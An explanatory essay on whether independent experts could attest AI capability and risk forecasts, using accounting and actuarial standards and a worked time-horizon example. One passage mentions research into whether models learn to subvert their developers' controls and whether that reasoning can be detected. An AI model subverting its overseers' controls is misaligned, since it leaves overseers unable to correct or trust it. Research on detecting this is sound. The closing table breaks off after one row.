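# Independent expert attestation of AI capability and risk forecasts

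## Forecasts of AI and the idea of certifying them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. An attestation is a signed statement by an independent, qualified person about a claim for which someone else is responsible. Accountants sign attestations about company accounts, and actuaries sign similar statements about the finances of pension schemes. No one yet routinely signs attestations about AI forecasts. Whether anyone could do so depends first on what those forecasts are and who relies on them.

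Some AI forecasts concern timing, such as the year in which a model will do a month of a programmer's work unaided. Others concern harm, such as the probability that someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon within five years. The two are related because a model usually needs a capability before it can cause harm with it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

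People have forecast AI progress for as long as the field has existed, mostly without much success. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides the methods into statistical ones, chiefly extending a trend line, and judgmental ones, which rely on asking people. Its best example of a successful forecast used a trend line. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess ratings gave them a single measure that everyone accepted. Most other forecasts were about something like "high-level machine intelligence", which had no such measure, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this vagueness is why they did badly.

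AI forecasts come from several kinds of sources. Developers forecast the abilities of models they have not yet trained. Research groups publish scenarios with dates, such as *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. Panels also make forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) spend four months on questions about catastrophic risk (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Governments can ask for forecasts too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatory companies estimate when their models will reach given levels of risk.

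Decisions depend on AI forecasts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing AI risk. One is a risk assessment that a developer makes before training a model, based on the abilities it expects the model to have, and uses to decide how to proceed. Developers have also made "if-then commitments", promises to pause training or tighten security once a model crosses a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, presents these as a way to accommodate people who disagree about how fast AI will progress. They do help with that, but a developer that needs a year to build the promised security still has to predict whether a model will cross the threshold before then.

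Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small group of forecasting specialists which research should come first. One of the highest priorities was how to validate forecasts that have not yet come due, and attestation is one possible way to do this.

### An invented forecast

Suppose a fictional developer publishes a forecast on 1 October 2026 that none of its models will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month (167 hours) before 1 January 2028.

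A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. To measure it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a skilled person 167 hours, but it would fail at about half of such tasks.

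The invented forecast stands on four assumptions:

- **Starting value.** The developer's best model has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours on 1 October 2026.
- **Doubling time.** The horizon doubles every six months.
- **Steady trend.** The doubling time stays the same through 2027. AI that helps with AI research does not shorten it, and a shortage of chips or data does not lengthen it.
- **Relevance of the test tasks.** Success on the test tasks means roughly what success on real work of the same length would mean.

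The first three give a horizon of 20 × 2^(*t*/6) hours after *t* months. On 1 January 2028, fifteen months in, the horizon is about 113 hours, and it passes 167 hours around the middle of April 2028. The forecast therefore has three and a half months to spare, which is less than it may sound, because it fails if the true doubling time is under about 4.9 months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon passes 167 hours in early October 2027.

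The formula does not include relevance, which affects how a reader can use the answer. If the test tasks are tidier than real work, the developer's figure of 167 hours can be correct, but a reader could still be wrong to take it to mean "can replace an employee for a month." A reader could also underestimate the model if it does better with a real company's tools and documents than in a test.

### Three parties and a signature

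An attestation involves three parties. The *responsible party*, here the developer, makes the forecast and answers for its assumptions. The *attester* is the person or firm that examines those assumptions and signs a statement. The *user* relies on that statement, and might be a regulator deciding when new rules must be in force, an insurer setting a premium, or a member of the developer's board.

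Independent attestation makes sense because the people who use a forecast cannot check it themselves. Much of the evidence about a developer's next model is secret, some of it for good reasons, and a layman could not interpret it anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for outside scrutiny of AI companies generally. It argues that publishing more cannot by itself produce well-founded trust, and that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves. Anthropic gives much the same reason for letting evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that it cannot publish details of its computing resources and training, so it shows them to outsiders who can publish reasoned conclusions.

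The roles of forecaster and attester have to stay separate. If the attester picks a six-month doubling time and then declares it reasonable, the user gets only one party's opinion, even though both parties appear to support it.

US Social Security supplies a working model of the text itself. In the Social Security Administration's *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025), the yearly account of the funds that pay old-age, survivors' and disability benefits, the chief actuary, Karen Glenn, put her name to a single paragraph. She stated that the methods follow sound and generally accepted actuarial principles. She then stated that the assumptions and the resulting estimates are "individually and in the aggregate, reasonable" for the purpose of judging the state of the funds. She ended with her credentials and confirmed that she met her profession's qualification standards for giving such an opinion.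 Glenn works for the agency that runs the programme, so she is less of an outsider than the definition of an attester demands, but the form of words is the one to keep in mind. (In the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), she wrote "in combination" where she had written "in the aggregate".)

The wording about the aggregate matters, as the invented forecast shows. Raising only the starting value, from 20 to 25 hours, puts the horizon on 1 January 2028 at 141 hours, and the forecast still holds. Shortening only the doubling time, from six months to five, puts it at 160 hours, and the forecast still holds. But making both changes puts it at 200 hours. An attester who checked each figure separately could find every one slightly favourable to the developer but defensible, and so sign off a forecast that favours the developer overall.

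### Other things outsiders do

A user who doubts the developer could commission a rival forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues had a separate firm, FutureSearch, provide independent forecasts for their research on timelines. This is useful, but if the developer forecasts that a threshold will be crossed in April 2028 and the rival forecasts August 2027, the user knows that they disagree but not whether the developer's figures had any support. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its guidance on third-party assessment. "Robustness" assessments apply the outsider's own methods, while "confirmatory" assessments examine how the developer did its work and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. An attestation of a forecast would be a signed confirmatory assessment. An attester may well run a private forecast as a check, but the signed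 opinion would be about the developer's forecast.

Testing is different because it examines a model that already exists. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, describes a typical example in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. None of these questions concerns 2028. Testing could settle the invented forecast's starting value and help assess its relevance, but it would not settle the doubling time or whether the trend is steady. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists among the limits of testing that it cannot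 reliably forecast the capabilities of future models, or even set an upper bound on those of present ones. The second limit also affects the starting value, since a model that scores 20 hours when one laboratory tests it may score higher when another does.

Peer review is less like attestation than it appears. A journal's reviewers, who are usually anonymous, read a manuscript and advise an editor on whether to publish it. They rarely see a company's private data, and they don't sign anything an insurer could rely on. A paper can also deserve publication because its assumptions are bold and interesting, but that doesn't help an insurer set a premium.

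That leaves auditing for compliance, where the outsider compares what a company does with a rule. The auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests that its safety policy promises and whether its board receives the results. A developer with a hopeless forecast could pass such an audit if the rule requires only that a forecast exist. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to cover both comparison with standards and *verification*, which means confirming whether a specific claim by a company is true. Their example is a figure for the computing power used to train a model, which an auditor with access to the records can confirm. But nobody can confirm in 2026 that a model will fall short of 167 hours at the end of 2027, so an attester can honestly sign only a weaker statement about the forecast, concerning the support for its assumptions.

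Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions fail. This suggestion does carry over directly to forecasts, since an attestation of the invented forecast would be worth very little the day after the developer released a model with a 60-hour horizon.

### The position in late 2026

As of late November 2026, there is no established practice of signing such statements about AI forecasts. No public example has come to light, though a developer and an insurer could have exchanged one privately. In the autumn, however, developers began giving outsiders access for other purposes.

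On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary, creates no certification process and names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour, because the signatories never settled who may carry them out. Her firm sells AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. The external auditor or evaluator's job under the accord is to judge whether a company's controls work, and it does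 not include assessing forecasts.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the access fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. OpenAI responded to such criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. That is a fair description, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*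 (2026) had found in April that there was little consensus on the protocols for outside assessments, their scope, or what should happen to the results.

The word "attestation" appears among OpenAI's protocols, but there it means that OpenAI itself vouches for facts to its outside assessors, for instance when they have learned something informally from an employee.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, but who would license and pay the auditors is still an open question. The nearest thing to an attested forecast is probably METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outsider's published assessment of a developer's argument about risk. METR agreed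 with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. The review covered the models of the previous July.

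## What an attestation says and does not say

Accountants already sign opinions on companies' forecasts, and their standards contain the most exact vocabulary available for doing so. The main American text is *Financial Forecasts and Projections* (AT 301), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US. The PCAOB took the text over from the accountants' own institute. Flood (2022), in *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2022*, describes the institute's current counterpart, AT-C 305. AT 301 is about sales and profits, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

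### Forecasts and projections

Under AT 301, a *forecast* shows what the responsible party expects to happen, given the conditions it expects and the actions it expects to take. A *projection* shows what it would expect if one or more *hypothetical assumptions* held. A hypothetical assumption has to fit the purpose of the projection but need not be likely. For example, a company might show its bank what would happen if the bank granted a loan.

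The invented developer's statement that no model will reach 167 hours before 2028 is a forecast, because the developer expects its time horizon to keep doubling every six months. The statement "if we receive no new chips in 2027, our models will stay under 167 hours" would be a projection if the developer expected to receive plenty of chips. A newspaper would probably report both statements in the same way.

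In AT 301, *key factors* are the significant matters on which a company's results depend, and assumptions are claims about those factors. For a hotel, the number of visitors to the city is a key factor, and "visitor numbers will grow by 3% a year" is an assumption. A doubling time of six months combines several key factors (chips, research staff, training methods) into one number. An examiner has to conclude that the responsible party explicitly identified every factor it expects to matter materially, and a developer that supplied only a doubling time would not have done so. The invented developer comes a little closer because its steady-trend assumption mentions chips, data and AI help with research. AT 301 allows conditions such as peace to stay implicit, as they usually do, but if a forecast depends on chips from Taiwan, an attester might want the assumption of peace written down.

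In the PCAOB's view, only the responsible party can answer for the assumptions, because the results depend on that party's own actions and plans. This reasoning applies well to a developer, which decides how much computing power to use for its next model. It applies less well to a research group that forecasts the whole industry, because the group controls none of the things it makes assumptions about, though it can still answer for its choice of assumptions.

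An accountant may help a client identify assumptions but must not describe this as preparing the forecast. If the accountant chooses the assumptions alone, AT 301 still permits an examination once the client has reviewed and adopted them. The international rules are stricter. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022), an attester who has done the measuring cannot turn the job into an attestation by having someone else accept responsibility for the result. The stricter rule seems better for AI because it keeps the forecaster and the attester separate.

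The difference between forecasts and projections also determines who may see the signed document. A document is for *general use* when it reaches people who are not negotiating directly with the responsible party, such as members of the public reading a share offer. They cannot ask questions, so AT 301 allows them only forecasts, which show what the responsible party expects. Projections are for *limited use*, for example by a bank that can ask about the hypothetical assumptions, or in a submission to a regulator. An accountant should not let a client attach the accountant's name to a projection meant for the general public, unless it supplements a forecast. Australian guidance is similar. *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2022), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), cites the securities regulator's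 guidance that a projection based on hypothetical assumptions is likely to mislead and should not appear in a public offer document.

Much published writing about the future of AI would fail this test. A scenario that begins "suppose AI research becomes fully automated in 2027" is a projection unless its authors expect that to happen, and under the accountants' rule an attester should not sign it for the general public, however careful the reasoning. The IAASB's standard on forecasts, ISAE 3400, also excludes anything written in general or narrative terms, though it says many of its procedures might suit such material.

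### What the examiner does

AT 301 provides for three services, and only an *examination* ends in an opinion. In a *compilation*, the accountant puts the client's figures into proper form, looks for obvious faults and gives no assurance. In *agreed-upon procedures*, named users choose the checks, accept responsibility for whether those checks are enough, and receive a list of findings. An insurer could use this last service to have an outsider recalculate a developer's time horizon from its test logs, without anyone claiming that the forecast was reasonable.

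For an examination, the accountant must learn the client's business and how it makes forecasts, then evaluate the support for each significant assumption. AT 301 counts an assumption as suitably supported if the "preponderance of information" supports it. The accountant considers whether the client consulted enough sources, whether the assumptions agree with those sources and with each other, whether past data are reliable and comparable over time, and whether the theory connecting the data to the assumption makes sense. The accountant also redoes the calculations and checks that the document discloses the assumptions. The accountant cannot give an opinion until someone senior at the client signs a letter accepting responsibility for the assumptions.

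For the invented forecast, the examiner would inspect the tests behind the 20-hour starting value and check whether earlier models took the same ones. If the developer switched tasks halfway through the series, some of the apparent six-month doubling could come from the switch. Redoing the calculation would take minutes. The examiner would spend most of the time checking the assumption that the trend stays steady, by reading chip orders, plans for data, and whatever the developer knows about how much AI speeds up its own research.

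ISAE 3400 adds two checks that would be particularly useful here. The attester should look at how accurate the client's previous forecasts were and why they missed, and should concentrate on the assumptions that most affect the result. In the invented forecast, the assumption that most affects the result is the doubling time.

The attester also has to consider how far ahead the forecast reaches, because assumptions become more speculative as the period lengthens. The IAASB suggests that a company introducing a new product might forecast only a short period, in segments of weeks or months. Each new AI model is arguably a new product, so one could argue either way about whether fifteen months is short enough, but it is hard to see how anyone could attest a forecast for 2040.

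### Two strengths of assurance

After a successful examination under AT 301, the accountant writes that "the underlying assumptions provide a reasonable basis for management's forecast". The accountant also warns that actual results usually differ from forecasts, perhaps materially, and disclaims any duty to update the report. The PCAOB states explicitly that the accountant gives no assurance that the client can achieve the forecast results.

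An attester gives a positive opinion like this under *reasonable assurance*, after doing enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. ("Reasonable" describes the attester's work, not the assumptions.) Under *limited assurance*, the attester does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

An opinion under ISAE 3400 has two parts. On the assumptions, the attester writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they fail to provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. On whether the client properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions, the attester gives a positive opinion. The IAASB chose the weaker wording for the assumptions because evidence about the future is itself speculative, though an attester who is sufficiently satisfied may give positive assurance on them too. The AUASB's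 Australian standard allows only limited assurance on the assumptions, but allows limited or positive assurance on the preparation.

This division fits the invented forecast well. Anyone can check the developer's arithmetic, but an attestation should use much weaker wording about whether the trend will hold. A single positive opinion covering both could make the trend look as certain as the arithmetic.

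### When the attester cannot approve

An attester who cannot give a clean opinion gives a modified one. The three standards use the same names but set somewhat different triggers.

| Form | PCAOB | IAASB | AUASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified: acceptable except for a stated matter | The document departs from the presentation rules, for instance by omitting accounting policies | Presentation or disclosure is inadequate | A problem is material but does not pervade the information |
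| Adverse: the claim lacks support | A significant assumption lacks a reasonable basis, or the client fails to disclose one; a departure from the presentation rules can also lead here | A significant assumption lacks a reasonable basis; inadequate disclosure can also lead here | Misstatements are both material and pervasive |
| Disclaimer: no opinion | Something prevents a necessary check | Something prevents a necessary check | Evidence is insufficient, and undetected errors could be material and pervasive |

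Under the US rule on qualified opinions, an accountant may not write that a forecast is reasonable "except for" one assumption, because the parts of a forecast depend on each other and a reader would find such a report difficult to interpret. An opinion that the invented AI forecast was reasonable except for its doubling time would cover very little of the forecast, because so much of it depends on that assumption.

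AT 301 illustrates an adverse opinion with a company that forecasts continuing sales under its federal defence contracts. The contracts are about to expire, no one is negotiating new ones, and the government has already hired another supplier. It illustrates a disclaimer with a company that expects 23% of its net income from a business in which it holds a stake. That business has made no forecast, so the accountant has nothing to check the figure against and gives no opinion on the forecast as a whole. An AI developer could easily receive a disclaimer for the same reason if its forecast depended on a chip supplier that would not share its production plans.

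Under ISAE 3400, an attester may also withdraw instead of giving an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, and should turn down the job if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. The AUASB requires the attester to discuss a modified conclusion with the client before writing the report, which gives the client a chance to correct the forecast and helps users if the client does so. But users may hear nothing from the attester about the worst forecasts. A developer whose attester withdrew could publish without an attestation, and nobody would notice as long as attestations were not expected.

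### The argument for attesting forecasts

The case that an attester could honestly and usefully sign an opinion on an AI forecast rests on three premises:

1. The opinion concerns the support available now, and not the outcome.
2. An attester can check that support now.
3. Users benefit from the check.

The wording of the accounting standards confirms that the opinion is about the support for a forecast's assumptions. Attested forecasts should, as a group, come true more often than other forecasts, since otherwise it would be hard to say what the support was worth. But the opinion doesn't commit the attester to any one forecast coming true.

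More practically, the standard opinion contains no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the attester thinks the forecast has a 60% or a 95% chance of coming true. For a forecast about catastrophic harm, that is most of what the reader wants to know. The developer could fix this by including a probability or a range in the forecast for the attester to examine. AT 301 already allows ranges, as long as the client does not choose them in a biased or misleading way.

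Whether anyone can check the support now depends on the assumption. The expiring defence contracts are among the easiest to check, since the attester can read them. The 20-hour starting value and the history behind the six-month doubling time are not much harder, if the developer opens its records. The steady trend is harder because records can show how much AI has sped up the developer's research so far, but no document in 2026 can show how much it will speed up research in late 2027. For that assumption, an attester can check only that the developer's reasons fit the evidence. Limited assurance may still be possible if the evidence is thin, but if there is none, the attester has to disclaim, and under AT 301 the disclaimer covers the whole forecast.

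The developer could avoid this by labelling the steady trend as hypothetical: "If the doubling time stays constant, no model will reach 167 hours before 2028." The attester would then need no support for that assumption, but the statement would become a projection, which is unsuitable for general use. The PCAOB also warns that as hypothetical assumptions become more numerous and significant, support for the other assumptions may not be enough to satisfy the examiner about the projection as a whole. The invented forecast depends so heavily on the steady trend that an insurer would learn little from the relabelled version beyond the starting value, the past doubling time and the arithmetic.

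New Zealand offers some evidence on whether users benefit. The country's standard-setter, XRB, reports that no regulation requires assurance on financial information for raising capital, but that companies often seek it voluntarily. Since these companies are the ones raising the money, this is better evidence that a signature helps to attract investors than that it benefits them. The clearer benefit to users is that an examiner might catch something like the expiring defence contracts.

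Users may still read the signature as a promise about the outcome. Even an accurate attestation can leave a user worse off if the user becomes less careful because "the experts signed it". Accountants expect this misreading and try to prevent it. They print a warning next to the opinion, restrict who may use projections, and avoid the wording "except for". In *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2012), an edition no longer in force, the AUASB also told accountants to refuse clients who intended to use the accountants' names inappropriately. These precautions may not work, and there seems to be no published study of how readers understand these opinions.

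The problem would probably be worse for AI. A headline such as "Experts certify that AI won't do a month's work before 2028" would reach many more people than the caveats. An insurer's analysts would be less likely to make this mistake, and could ask the attester what the opinion covers. So the premise that users benefit is fairly convincing for professionals who can question the attester, but doubtful for the general public. At least until readers have some experience of such opinions, this is a reason to be stricter than AT 301, which treats forecasts as fit for general use.

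### When the outcome misleads

An attester can be right to approve a forecast that turns out to be false. Suppose the developer's records show that its horizon has doubled every five to seven months across its last six models, that it has ordered enough chips for 2027, and that AI help has sped up its research only slightly. Six months is then a reasonable doubling time, and the attester is right to approve the forecast that no model will reach 167 hours before 2028. The approval would still have been right even if AI then sped up the research far more in 2027 than any of the data had suggested, and a model reached 167 hours that November.

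Now suppose the records show a doubling every four months for the past two years, and the developer assumed six months because it wanted a reassuring answer. If the four-month trend continues and a model reaches 167 hours in 2027, the forecast will be false. The forecast could still come true if, for example, a fire at a chip factory delayed the developer's next model until 2028. An attester who approved the forecast would be equally wrong in either case, but would probably escape blame if it came true, because people rarely investigate forecasts that come true.

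Keeping a file of the work helps prevent attesters from blaming every failure on bad luck, which would make them impossible to fault. The AUASB requires a file from which an experienced outsider could understand what the attester did, found and judged. A reviewer in 2028 could use it to check whether the four-month doublings were already in the records in 2026. Without the file, every failure would look obvious in hindsight, which also matters for liability.

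A forecast's outcome is evidence of how careful its attester was, but one outcome is weak evidence. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 80% of the forecasts approved by careful attesters come true, and 40% of those approved by careless ones. A user who starts out 90% confident that an attester is careful should still be 75% confident after one failure, but only 25% confident after three in a row. This calculation treats the failures as independent, but AI forecasts that cover the same period are not, because one unexpected advance could make all of them fail together. It could therefore take many years to learn from results alone which attesters were any good.

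### A specimen

The sample attestation below follows the international practice of giving separate opinions on the assumptions and the calculation. The developer, insurer, attester and evidence are all invented.

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY: attestation of an invented forecast**
>
> **To:** the Developer's board and the Insurer, for their use only
>
> **Date:** 20 November 2026
>
> **Scope.** We examined the Developer's forecast, dated 1 October 2026, that none of its models will reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours before 1 January 2028. The Developer chose the assumptions and is responsible for them. We inspected the test records of its last six models, reran a sample of the tests, and read its chip orders, its plans for training data and its estimates of how much AI speeds up its research.
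>
> **Assumptions (limited assurance).** We found nothing that leads us to believe that the starting value of 20 hours, the doubling time of six months and the steady trend, taken together, fail to give the forecast a reasonable basis.
>
> **Calculation (reasonable assurance).** In our opinion, the Developer calculated the forecast correctly from these assumptions.
>
> **Sensitivity.** The forecast will fail if the doubling time averages less than about 4.9 months.
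>
> **Exclusions.** We give no opinion on whether the forecast will come true, on other developers' models, on whether success in the tests means success in real work, or on any harm the models may cause.
>
> **Expiry.** This attestation lapses if any of the Developer's models reaches a horizon of 40 hours before 1 February 2027, and in any case on 1 April 2027.
>
> *[Name, qualifications, firm and signature]*

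The expiry clause goes beyond AT 301, under which the accountant only disclaims any duty to update. It is based on a suggestion by Brundage and colleagues that findings should expire when their conditions no longer hold. A model that reached 40 hours by the start of February would have doubled the horizon in four months, a pace that would make the forecast wrong if it continued.

Excluding real work from the attestation is defensible only because the forecast, as worded, is about a test result. The developer listed the relevance of its tests among its assumptions, so an accountant might object that leaving that assumption out amounts to an "except for" qualification. If the developer told the insurer that, before 2028, its models could not replace an employee for a month, the attester would also have to examine the relevance of the tests or disclaim an opinion.

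## What makes an assumption reasonable

The specimen attestation depends on the phrase "a reasonable basis", so an attester needs a way to tell whether an assumption is reasonable. American actuaries have an unusually detailed test in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Selection of Assumptions for Measuring Pension Obligations* (2023), known as Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 27. It covers estimates of what a pension plan owes, which depend on assumptions about investment returns, pay rises and how long the members will live. The current version took effect on 1 January 2025. Like the accounting standards, it applies to AI only by analogy.

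### The actuaries' test

Under ASOP No. 27 an actuary uses professional judgement to choose assumptions, and an assumption is reasonable if it meets four criteria:

- It is appropriate for the purpose of the measurement.
- It reflects relevant current and historical data, as far as these are reasonably available.
- It reflects the actuary's own estimate of the future, the estimates implicit in market prices, or both.
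- The actuary expects it to have no significant bias, meaning that it is neither significantly optimistic nor significantly pessimistic.

The actuary may depart from the last criterion on purpose, for instance to leave a margin for bad outcomes, but has to disclose the adjustment. In a forecast meant to reassure an insurer about AI, this would mean assuming a shorter doubling time than the developer expects.

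The board also warns that old figures may no longer apply if conditions have changed, and that an actuary should not give undue weight to experience that is thin or unlikely to repeat itself. If many employees left last year because of a single round of redundancies, it may be unreasonable to assume that others will keep leaving at that rate. For a small plan, industry or national data may be a better guide than the plan's own. The invented developer is like a small plan, because its six-month doubling time comes from its last six models. An attester who followed the actuaries' guidance would compare that doubling time with figures for the whole industry.

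Actuaries have to make an assumption about future improvements in mortality. They may assume zero improvement, but the board says that uncertainty about future improvement does not by itself make zero reasonable. The same rule bears on the steady-trend assumption, under which the invented developer assumes that AI will do nothing to shorten the doubling time through 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI will speed up AI research doesn't support assuming that it will have no effect.

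### When someone else set the assumption

Pension actuaries often work with assumptions they did not choose, such as an expected investment return set by a plan's trustees or a legislature. An attester of AI forecasts would always be in this position.

ASOP No. 27 requires the actuary to assess such assumptions each time they measure the plan's obligations. In the report, the actuary must name the source of each assumption and identify any that significantly conflicts with what they consider reasonable or that they cannot assess. If the actuary finds no conflict in an assumption that significantly affects the result, the report must include the analysis behind that finding.

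An actuary has to show that their own assumption is reasonable. The standard is lower when someone else chose the assumption, because the actuary then has to show only that it does not significantly conflict with what is reasonable.

The actuary need not assess assumptions that the law prescribes, unless a government prescribes them for a plan it sponsors itself. For example, if a city chooses the investment return for its own employees' plan, the actuary still has to assess it. By analogy, an attester might reasonably accept a doubling time that a regulator prescribed for every developer, but not one that a developer wrote into its own safety policy.

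When nobody can assess an assumption, an actuary discloses the problem and still delivers the report, while an accountant has to disclaim an opinion on the whole forecast. The accountants' rule is better for AI forecasts like the invented example, where the result depends mostly on a single assumption.

### Suitable support

The PCAOB asks whether the preponderance of information supports each significant assumption. The actuaries' last criterion is instead about whether the assumption is biased in one direction, so an assumption can pass either test and fail the other.

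Suppose the evidence fits any doubling time between four and six and a half months, and a developer picks six. An accountant might accept that figure because real evidence supports it, but an actuary would object that the developer had picked from the more reassuring end of the range. Now suppose a developer has almost no data and guesses five months without meaning to mislead anyone. The guess may be unbiased, but the accountant should not accept it because little information supports it.

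AT 301's rule against bias applies only to forecasts given as ranges. Someone senior at the client must confirm in writing that the choice of range was not biased. An attester of AI forecasts would do well to apply the actuaries' bias test to single figures as well as ranges.

### Reasonable separately, unreasonable together

Under ASOP No. 27, an actuary's assumptions should also have no significant bias when combined. As in the invented forecast above, two small biases in the same direction add up, and the effect grows with more assumptions.

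Suppose a forecast depends on four independent, equally important assumptions. The developer sets each at a favourable value, and for each the attester thinks there is a one in five chance that the truth is at least that favourable. None of the four values is outrageous, but if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the overall result is at least as favourable as the forecast is only about one in twenty. Errors in a forecast normally partly cancel out because some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but they don't when the developer leans the same way every time.

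The assumptions in an AI forecast often depend on each other. If a developer understates the time horizon of its newest model, it gets a starting value that is too low and a doubling time that is too long, because the trend line through its models rises less steeply. So an attester who revises the starting value has to recheck the doubling time.

Both professions separately require assumptions to be consistent with one another. In the actuaries' example, an actuary who assumes that more people will leave an employer because its business is shrinking may also have to change the assumptions about retirement and pay. An AI developer might tell investors that AI will double its researchers' output next year, and tell its insurer that AI will not affect the doubling time. Both could be true if research gets harder at the same pace, but an attester should ask the developer to explain.

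### The calculation with real figures

Public data can be used to test the invented forecast. In January METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which measures models on 228 tasks, up from 170. It put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. The forecast's threshold of 167 hours (10,020 minutes) is about 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings.

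The date on which the trend reaches 167 hours is therefore the release date plus about five doubling times. METR's table has three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go:

- Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every 196 days. At that rate it reaches 167 hours in July 2028.
- Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days, which gives September 2027.
- Since 2024, it has doubled every 89 days, which gives February 2027.

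The forecast is true only if the doubling time is at least about 155 days. All three rates come from the same table, but only the slowest meets that condition.

Changing the tasks can also change the answer. On the older set of 170 tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Those figures give March 2028, so the forecast comes true, while the same calculation with the newer tasks gives September 2027. METR considers the newer set an improvement, but a developer could have defended using either in early 2026. Combining the 320 minutes from the new set with the 165 days from the old one would not have been defensible, because the two figures come from different measurements.

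The result also goes out of date quickly. On 5 February 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. Repeating the calculation from that measurement gives January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. If an attester had approved the forecast in December 2025, relying on the slowest rate, the forecast's margin would have shrunk from almost seven months to seven weeks by February.

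ASOP No. 27 requires actuaries to reconsider their assumptions at each measurement date. Fixed dates are not enough for AI, because one new model can use up most of the margin. This supports the specimen's early-expiry clause.

### How firm the starting value is

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its results, which shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In March METR (2026) reported that a mistaken extra term in the fitting had made the curves too shallow, which overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction on 3 March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% cut to the Opus 4.5 figure would delay the dates above by four to nine weeks. The doubling times in the January table were probably slightly too short, since the mistake inflated the newest models' horizons most. An attester who carefully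 checked the developer's arithmetic in January would still have missed this mistake.

Ordinary choices of method affect the estimate more than the mistake did. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, the figure falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model scored high on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR also tried correcting for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people. These errors can be large, because human testers had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR had to estimate the rest. With both changes, the figure is 5 hours 20 minutes, the same as METR had published in January for the previous model.

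METR stressed that the correction for errors in task length is very uncertain. It also found that most reasonable alternatives gave results within its confidence intervals, but those are wide, running from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. In a separate January post on the method's limits, one of the main authors behind METR's original research complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

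The table below repeats the calculation from several starting values. The last row uses an 80% success rate.

| Starting value | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5: 320 minutes, November 2025 | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
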